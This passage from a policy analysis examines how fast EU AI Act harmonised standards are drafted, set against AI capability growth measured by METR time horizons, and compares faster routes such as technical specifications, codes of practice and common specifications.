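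| Period | Length | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Formal vote with editing and translation, old length | 18 weeks | 2.2 times |
| EN 18286, from project approval to publication | 21 months | 57 times |
| Average drafting time for a harmonised standard that began in Europe | 3.1 years | 1,300 times |

A 1,300-fold increase would take a model from one-hour tasks to tasks that require more than seven months of full-time work. This calculation is not a forecast. The pace was slower until recently. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts it at a little less than two doublings a year between 2019 and 2025.

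The doubling time seems more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

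The doublings also aren't equal steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Progress also depends on the kind of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

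These figures matter less for a hospital's image classifier, which may hardly change in three years, than for a hiring tool built on a general-purpose model. The hiring tool can change whenever its supplier switches to a newer model. Legislators expect such systems, and the Regulation's new list of technologies for the organisations that assess high-risk AI includes generative systems and "Agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

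Even a good test can quickly become outdated, as METR's did. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in March 2026 that the best model's time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model was completing so many of the tasks that METR could no longer use them to measure its ability precisely. METR had introduced the measure only a year earlier and has since had to add much longer tasks. If a standards committee had chosen the original tasks at the start of an average project, they would have stopped distinguishing between the best models about two years before publication.

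### Which requirements go out of date?

Not every clause ages like a test. The examples below are invented requirements for hiring software.

| Type | Example | What could make it outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Named test | Run a particular bias test on a particular set of CVs | Developers train their systems on those CVs |
| Threshold | Extract at least 90 percent of qualifications correctly | Nearly every system passes |
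| Attack list | Resist 12 known ways of hiding instructions in a CV | Attackers find a thirteenth |
| Risk management | Identify whom the software could harm, and check again after each major change | Very little |
| Records | Log each ranking and the software version that produced it | The software starts taking actions that the log doesn't cover |
| Responsibility | Name a manager who can withdraw the product | Almost nothing |

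The first three types can go out of date within months. The others usually last for years, because they concern what the company does rather than what the technology can do. EN 18286, on quality management, consists mainly of these longer-lasting types. The standards still missing, on bias, cybersecurity and accuracy, probably need more of the first three.

Slow-ageing requirements also have a drawback, because they leave more for somebody to decide later. One example is the Regulation's new ban on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent. A provider of a general image generator needs "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the preamble, these are judged against the state of the art, and content filters and training a model to refuse such requests are only examples. The examples can become outdated without affecting the requirement, but a provider can't tell from the text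 alone whether its filter is good enough, as it could with a named test for as long as that test remained useful.

Skipping the formal vote doesn't necessarily mean a standard will have newer tests when it is published. Under the October 2025 decision, the technical text stays the same from the start of editing before the enquiry until publication. With the durations used in May 2026, editing, translation and the enquiry took 25 weeks. Under the ordinary procedure, the committee could update a test after the enquiry, and the steps from there to the end of the formal vote took 18 weeks. The standard would come out later, but its tests could be seven weeks more recent at publication. Under either procedure, the tests would then stay the same until the next edition.

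### How much time does a formal vote take?

The 18-week figure comes from CEN-CENELEC's *Webinar for Standard Drafters* (2026), which allows five weeks for editing, five for translation and eight for the ballot. With the shorter ballot and parallel translation that CEN-CENELEC introduced in late 2026, the whole step takes about nine weeks if editing still takes five. The table compares both durations with the Commission's averages for 2024.

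| Period | Average length | Share taken by an 18-week vote | Share taken by a 9-week vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, for standards that began in Europe | 3.1 years | 11% | 6% |
| The same drafting plus the steps to citation | 4.3 years | 8% | 4% |
| Whole process, from preparing the request to citation | 6.1 years | 6% | 3% |

The saving could be a little smaller, because a standard that skips the vote may still need editing before publication. It could also be larger, because skipping the vote may avoid a second legal assessment. Drafters of a harmonised standard request an assessment before each ballot, and CEN-CENELEC warn that this can cause delay.

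The October 2025 decision would have saved more time because it also postponed answering the enquiry comments. For EN 18286, answering the comments and holding the formal vote took 20 weeks in all. But the committee would still have had to answer those comments for the next edition, so it would have spent part of the saved time later.

The first draft standard for the AI Act took 29 months from the Commission's request to be ready for enquiry, more than six times as long as the 20 weeks. The draft on bias went out for public comment in October 2026, 18 months after the Commission had wanted the finished standard. Skipping a nine-week vote would recover about a ninth of that delay.

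Drafting modestly faster could save as much time. If the average of 3.1 years includes one enquiry and one formal vote at the old lengths, about 119 weeks remain for writing and answering comments. A committee that did this work 15 percent faster would save 18 weeks, and one that did it 8 percent faster would save nine weeks, the length of the new formal vote.

### When is skipping the vote worth it?

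A skipped vote does more good than harm if

months of earlier coverage × value of each month > added chance of a serious defect × monthly cost of the defect × months until correction

Suppose that each month in which the high-risk requirements apply is worth 10 points to the public, and that skipping the vote raises the chance of a serious defect by 10 percentage points. Such a defect removes half the protection, so the public loses 5 points a month until a corrected edition gains legal effect. That takes 24 months, about as long as EN 18286 took. The expected loss from skipping the vote is 0.10 × 5 × 24, or 12 points. All the inputs are invented except the 24 months.

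| Situation | Earlier coverage | Benefit | Expected cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements start when the standard is ready; 18-week vote | 4 months | 40 | 12 | Skip the vote |
| Requirements start when the standard is ready; 9-week vote | 2 months | 20 | 12 | Skip the vote |
| As above, but the correction takes 90 months because the committee waits for the five-year review | 2 months | 20 | 45 | Hold the vote |
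| Requirements start on a fixed date, and the standard will be ready either way | None | 0 | 12 | Hold the vote |

The added chance of a defect is the hardest number to estimate. In McQuistin and colleagues' study of the IETF, the share of documents with reported errors was 22 percentage points higher without a specialist review. A formal vote is a less thorough check than a specialist review, so 10 points may be too high. In the second row, holding the vote becomes the better choice only if the added chance reaches about 17 percent, while in the last row any added chance is enough.

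The answer therefore depends mostly on whether the weeks saved make the requirements apply sooner. They might have under the Commission's original proposal, but under the fixed dates, publishing a standard in June 2027 instead of August doesn't protect anybody two months earlier.

An earlier standard would still give companies more time to prepare. If the bias draft passes its enquiry and then moves as fast as EN 18286 did, the Commission will cite it around October 2027, about two months before the requirements apply. Publishing it straight after the enquiry, with all comments postponed, would give companies nearly seven months. That would considerably help a supplier that has to redesign its software, but the supplier might have to do so again when the corrected edition appears.

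Finishing sooner could also prevent another postponement. In the example, a further delay of 16 months would lose 160 points, so to break even, skipping the vote would have to reduce the chance of such a delay by 7.5 percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible for a standard that would otherwise arrive in November 2027, but much less plausible for one expected in the spring.

### Why is a defect in a harmonised standard so costly?

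The harm a defect does depends on what else protects people while it lasts. Suppose a bias test fails to detect discrimination against older applicants. If the test appears only in voluntary guidance, an authority can tell a supplier that passing it isn't enough to meet the law, but this is much harder when the test is part of a cited standard, because of the presumption of conformity.

In the example, suppose that without the presumption, authorities would catch enough of these cases to reduce the defect's harm from 5 points a month to 2. The expected harm from skipping the vote would fall from 12 points to 4.8. Skipping it would then break even if it reduced the chance of another postponement by 3 percentage points, instead of 7.5.

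The presumption of conformity also spreads a flawed test to more suppliers. A mistake in one supplier's own test affects only the people its software assesses, but many suppliers will use the test in a harmonised standard because it is the easiest way to show compliance. They have little reason to look for flaws in a test their products pass.

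## Can standards be issued quickly without giving up agreement?

A standards body can limit the harm from a flawed standard by giving a rushed text less legal weight or an expiry date, or by putting tests that will soon be outdated in a separate document. Someone outside the committee can also write the first draft or even the final text. Regulators and standards bodies have already tried most of these options for AI.

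### Provisional documents

CEN and CENELEC can publish a technical specification when a subject is still developing or when members can't agree on a full standard. National bodies vote on it, but there is no public enquiry, and countries may keep national standards that conflict with it. The specification is valid for three years at first, and after two years CEN asks its members whether to turn it into a full standard. A workshop agreement, such as CEN's 2020 mask guide, requires even less consensus, because only the workshop's participants have to approve it.

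Several technical specifications for AI already exist. ISO and IEC published one in 2024 on reducing unwanted bias in machine learning, and JTC 21 adopted it for Europe. A supplier of CV-sorting software could therefore look up methods for reducing bias about two years before the draft harmonised standard on bias went out for public comment. But following a technical specification gives no presumption of conformity.

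An expiry date can also make a later correction easier to negotiate. Suppose a large supplier likes a weak test for hiring software. If the test is in a full standard, the supplier can keep it by resisting every change. But if the document expires after three years, the supplier loses the test unless the committee agrees on a new edition, so delay again hurts both sides. This only works if the supplier believes that the committee will let the document lapse. By the expiry date, hundreds of companies may have built their procedures around the test, and the committee will be under pressure to extend it.

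A technical specification also skips the stage when outsiders have their best chance to comment. Its lower legal status makes that more acceptable, but the full standard will often start from the provisional text.

### Separating requirements from tests

A standard could state its lasting requirements in a core document and put the tests in annexes that the committee updates every year or so. The core might require a supplier to test hiring software for bias after each major change, while an annex specifies which test and data to use.

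The US government has long done something similar for encryption products. Its measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), issued a standard called FIPS 140-2 in 2001 and listed the approved encryption methods in annexes. NIST revised the annexes repeatedly but didn't replace the standard itself until 2019. This was easy because NIST controlled both the standard and the annexes.

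A European committee would find it harder. The Commission cites a particular edition in the *Official Journal*, so a new test needs a new citation before it carries a presumption of conformity. Under the procedure introduced in late 2026, editing, preparation and the enquiry take about 21 weeks, and ratification takes another month. If the Commission then took three months to cite a new annex, as it did for EN 18286, the annex would gain legal effect about nine months after it was written, even if nobody objected. That is still much less than the roughly two years a new edition of a whole standard might take.

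No AI Act draft is known to work this way. JTC 21 split its draft on logging, transparency and human oversight by subject, which doesn't separate the lasting clauses from the short-lived ones. The closest example is JTC 21's checklist of AI risks, which the committee moved from the risk management standard to a technical report. It can revise the checklist without reopening the standard, but only because the checklist contains no requirements.

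CEN and CENELEC (2025) expect their SMART standards initiative, which aims to make standards machine-readable, to help with speed. Machine-readable text should make a changed clause easier to publish and find, but the members still have to agree on the change.

The bigger difficulty is that members often disagree about the tests themselves. A committee could agree within weeks that hiring software must pass "the bias test in Annex A", but whoever controls Annex A would then make the important decision. If every update to the annex needs full consensus, the split saves little time, but if a small group can decide alone, the broad agreement covers only the easier part. As a compromise, the committee could agree in the core on what any new test must achieve, such as a minimum rate of detecting known cases of discrimination. A smaller group could then replace a test quickly, and outsiders could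 check whether the new one met the conditions.

### Letting a public body write the first draft

In March 2025 NIST announced a pilot project on "zero drafts", which are texts it prepares before a standards committee starts work. NIST takes suggestions from anyone, writes as complete a draft as it can and offers it to a standards body. The body puts the draft through its ordinary procedure and can change or reject it.

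The project therefore keeps every stage at which people agree. It saves time only if a committee works faster from a draft than from scratch. In 2025, NIST published outlines of two drafts for comment, one on documenting datasets and AI models and one on testing and evaluating AI systems. The outlines show what the drafts are meant to cover, but the time saved will depend on what committees do with the full texts.

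The UK government consulted on a draft code for the cybersecurity of AI in 2024, published the code in January 2025 and offered it to ETSI. ETSI turned it into a technical specification by April and a full European standard by December, 11 months after the code's publication. By comparison, EN 18286 took 21 months from approval to publication.

The comparison makes the British approach look a little faster than it was, because it leaves out the time the government spent on drafting and consultation. ETSI's standard also sets baseline security practices and doesn't give companies a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, so companies had less reason to fight over it. But the case shows that a committee can take over a public body's text and finish it within a year.

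A first draft written by a government agency may also weaken the vested interests that prolong a war of attrition. If a company writes the first draft, its own product probably passes the proposed test already, and its rivals have to catch up. An agency has no product to protect. However, writing the draft gives the agency a lot of influence, because a committee is more likely to edit an existing clause than to invent a different approach. If mostly large companies answer the agency's consultation, their preferences may be in the text before the committee meets.

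This approach would have suited some of JTC 21's drafts better than others. An agency could have supplied much of the text missing from the datasets draft, but redrafting wouldn't have settled the disputes over risk management.

### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU set rules for general-purpose models without waiting for a standards committee. The AI Act called for a code of practice by 2 May 2025 to explain how providers of these models could meet their obligations under the Act, which applied from August 2025.

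The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 participants, among them AI companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. They discussed the text in four working groups and sent written comments, but they never voted, and the chairs decided what went into each draft.

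| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Opening meeting | n/a |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 6 weeks |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 5 weeks |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | 12 weeks |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code | 17 weeks |

The code was ten weeks late, but it took only a little over nine months. JTC 21 took more than three times as long just to get its first draft to a public enquiry.

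The chairs could work this fast because they could end an argument by writing the next draft. Their role was much like that of the neutral party in Farrell and Simcoe's model, except that they decided based on reasons rather than at random. The law also discouraged stalling, because the obligations would apply regardless, and the Commission could impose common rules itself if the code wasn't ready by August 2025 or the AI Office found it inadequate.

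Many participants still objected. They had only two weeks to comment on the first draft, which is hard for a small organisation. Corporate Europe Observatory, which later complained to the Ombudsman about the AI Act standards, criticised the separate workshops that model providers had with the chairs. Civil society groups objected when the third draft no longer required every provider of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, and instead put it on a list of risks to consider. Copyright holders said the final code failed to protect their work.

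By 1 August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A standards committee might well have failed to reach consensus on the same text, because copyright holders, an important interest, opposed it to the end. The code didn't need their agreement. Instead of requiring consensus among the participants, it let each company decide whether to sign. If a company refused, the others could still use the code, and the company still had to follow the law.

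This arrangement gave the main developers much more bargaining power than other groups. The chairs wanted them to sign, so a developer could threaten not to. A trade union or a group of authors could not make that threat because its signature wasn't needed. In a committee, unions and authors could at least maintain an objection that the chair had to take into account, or persuade national bodies to vote no.

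The code also has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard. A provider can rely on it to show compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but it doesn't carry a presumption of conformity. A provider that doesn't sign has to show compliance with the Act in some other way.

The method would be difficult to copy for high-risk systems because only a few companies make the most capable general-purpose models, while thousands may sell software for hiring, credit scoring or medical diagnosis. The EU could still borrow the idea of independent chairs, who could write the disputed clauses of a standard before national bodies comment and vote as usual. CEN and CENELEC's small drafting group of October 2025 was similar, except that its members came from the committee.

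### Can the Commission write the rules itself?

Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications. KAN, a German organisation that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, describes these specifications in *Omnibus packages* as an alternative when the standards bodies deliver no standard or an inadequate one.

First, the Commission must have requested a standard and not received what it asked for, because the standards bodies refused the request, missed the deadline, ignored parts of the request or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. Second, the Commission must not have cited a suitable standard in the *Official Journal* and must not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

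The Commission then consults an advisory forum, in which CEN, CENELEC and ETSI have permanent seats, and submits its text to a committee of EU governments. Approval requires votes from 55 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. The thresholds are nearly the same as in a CEN ballot, but governments vote instead of national standards bodies. Companies, consumers and trade unions do not need to reach consensus.

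Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. They are slightly harder to avoid, because a company that uses another method must justify that its method is at least as good. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

Only EN 18286 met the August 2026 deadline in the Commission's revised request, so the first condition seems easy to satisfy for the others. The second is less clear, since CEN and CENELEC said in October that those standards were close to publication. In July, legislators had listed late common specifications among the reasons for postponing the high-risk requirements.

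The Commission isn't always quick when it writes technical rules itself. The EU's medical device law required common specifications by May 2021 for certain products without a medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses and lasers for removing tattoos, but the Commission didn't adopt them until December 2022. It needs the same scarce experts as a standards committee, and a bias test is no easier to design without a committee vote.

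### Does the threat speed up agreement?

In theory, common specifications could work like a neutral tie-breaker, provided the companies believe the Commission will act and none of them expects to prefer the Commission's text to a rival's method. Suppose a company values its own test method at 10 and its rival's at 6. If it expects the Commission to write a text it values at 4, it should accept the rival's method before the Commission steps in. If it expects a text it values at 7, it has a reason to hold out.

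The threat probably works better on the standards bodies than on the companies. CEN and CENELEC lose part of their role whenever the Commission writes the rules, so they have a strong reason to show that they can deliver. They can't make two companies agree, but they can shorten ballots and set up drafting groups, as they decided to do in October 2025. That decision came a few months after the Commission proposed using common specifications in more product laws. The threat may have had some effect, but the legal deadline and the state of the AI drafts would explain the decision just as well.

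The wider proposal was part of the Omnibus IV package. A Commission document published by Europaudvalget (2025), the Danish parliament's European affairs committee, describes its aim as "faster unblocking of market access" where a standard is missing or the need is urgent. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026) lists the laws that one part of the package would amend, including those on machinery, batteries, protective equipment and gas appliances.

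Industry groups objected strongly. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the Commission’s proposal on Common Specifications* (2025) supported faster standards but warned that the proposal would create a parallel structure and undermine the existing partnership between the Commission and industry. *Joint statement Common Specifications*, published by the Spanish standards body UNE, called the process for adopting the specifications "unclear and untransparent" and suggested that the Commission could instead use an existing procedure for recognising outside technical specifications.

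The industry groups have an interest in keeping decisions in committees where they have many experts, but their complaint about the process has support outside industry. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, also recommends clearer safeguards for transparency, inclusiveness and legitimacy, and it would limit the specifications to well-defined exceptional cases.

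### How the options compare

The table uses the AI Act's current rules. The times come from single cases or averages, so they give only a rough idea of how long another document would take.

| Option | Speed | Breadth of agreement | Ease of correction | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmonised standard | 4.3 years on average for drafting and citation, if it begins in Europe | Consensus in committee, then national votes | Slow; about two years at EN 18286's pace | Presumption of conformity once cited |
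| Technical specification | Saves the public enquiry, but not disputes in drafting | Committee and a national vote | Review due within three years | No presumption |
| Workshop agreement | About three months for the mask guide | Workshop participants only | Fairly easy | No presumption |
| Core standard with separate tests | Core takes as long as before; at least nine months for each new test | Broad for the core; depends on who updates the tests | Easier for tests than for the core | Presumption for each cited edition |
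| First draft by a public body | 11 months from UK code to ETSI standard | Same as for an ordinary standard | Same as for an ordinary standard | Same as for an ordinary standard |
| Code of practice | Just over nine months | Wide consultation; chairs decide and companies choose whether to sign | Needs a new draft and assessment, but no national ballots | Can be used to show compliance; no presumption |
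| Common specifications | Uncertain; about 18 months late for some medical device rules | Vote of EU governments | Commission can amend them after another government vote | Presumption of conformity |

Having a public body write the first draft is the only option that can save time while keeping both the usual level of agreement and full legal effect. It also does the least to resolve a real dispute. Documents that need less agreement mostly have less legal effect too, except for common specifications, where a vote of governments replaces the committee's consensus.

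### The October 2026 reform proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would change some of these combinations. Preparation included an evaluation in July 2025 and a public consultation that autumn, according to EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), a summary of a hearing at the European Economic and Social Committee. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission wants clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and a clearer role for common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure". The proposal would also make more use of outside technical specifications and let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised.

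The most important change for texts written quickly may be the use of "interim deliverables" to support conformity while a committee is still working on the full standard. The president of SMEunited, which represents small firms, welcomed a related idea in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), saying that citing technical specifications could give these firms a presumption of conformity sooner.

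A small supplier of hiring software would benefit from a recognised test in 2027 instead of 2029. But if an interim bias test gained a presumption of conformity, a flaw in it could protect discriminatory products, just as a flaw in a full standard could. Legislators could reduce that risk by making the presumption expire on a fixed date and by letting the Commission withhold it from doubtful clauses, as it did with EN 18031.

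Sending requests to other organisations could save time where the experts already work there. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek organisation that promotes open technologies, points out in *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026) that many important software standards come from organisations without official recognition in Europe. It expects that sending requests to such organisations would reduce the backlog at CEN, CENELEC and ETSI and involve the relevant people from the start. The existing bodies would also face some pressure because they could lose requests to other organisations.

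CEN and CENELEC support the aim of faster standards but think parts of the European Commission's proposal could weaken the system. In a statement reported in Zazoom Social News' *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE* (2026), they call for a stronger system that isn't fragmented, and defend a model based on consensus and national participation. They have a stake in the outcome because they would lose their special position under the proposal, but fragmentation is a real risk. A company that is losing an argument in one organisation could try to get the work moved to another, where the argument would start again.

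The small-business groups also worry about fragmentation, and want both common specifications and the newly designated organisations to remain a strict last resort. BDI, which represents German industry, took a similar position before the proposal. In *Regulation (EU) No. 1025/2012 on European Standardisation*, it asked for targeted changes that would keep harmonised standards as the "backbone of EU product legislation". ΕΕΛΛΑΚ likes the proposal much more, but also wants common specifications only as a last resort, and notes that Omnibus IV has a different procedure for them.

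The change these groups want would weaken the new deadlines. The harder it is for the Commission to adopt common specifications, the less likely a missed deadline is to have a definite consequence. But if the Commission could adopt them easily, companies might stop negotiating in committee and lobby the Commission instead. A possible compromise is to set strict conditions and a fixed date, so that everyone knows in advance when the Commission will start writing them.

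According to ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, the proposal would require standards organisations to publish a list of the stakeholders involved in developing each standard. For the AI Act standards, that could settle part of the argument about how much of JTC 21 is industry, if the list includes the experts' employers. The proposal also strengthens the duty to ensure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities. But the small-business groups fear that the proposal limits their role to standards that support EU law, and that free access to those standards will reduce the money available for participation.

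### Where could two years come from?

The Commission estimates that its measures would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento* (Bonini, 2026) reports an expected saving of €300 million a year. Neither figure shows how much of the time saved would come from shortening the committee's discussions.

The Commission cited EN 18286 within three months, while the 2024 average was 1.2 years. Citing every standard within three months would save nearly a year. Halving the 1.7 years that an average request takes would save another ten months. Together these changes would save about 1.8 years, almost the whole target, without shortening drafting, the enquiry or the formal vote.

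Such savings would not be automatic. The Commission reviewed EN 18286 before the formal vote and cited it quickly afterwards, but early review requires assessors' time sooner. A rushed request can cause delay later, as JTC 21 found when it started work before the AI Act was finished. If the Commission counts an interim document as the end of a project, the average project time could fall to four years even though the full standards take as long as before.

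The European Parliament and EU governments still have to agree on the proposal, so it will probably come too late for most of the first AI Act standards. But the Commission could review drafts earlier and cite finished standards faster without a new law.
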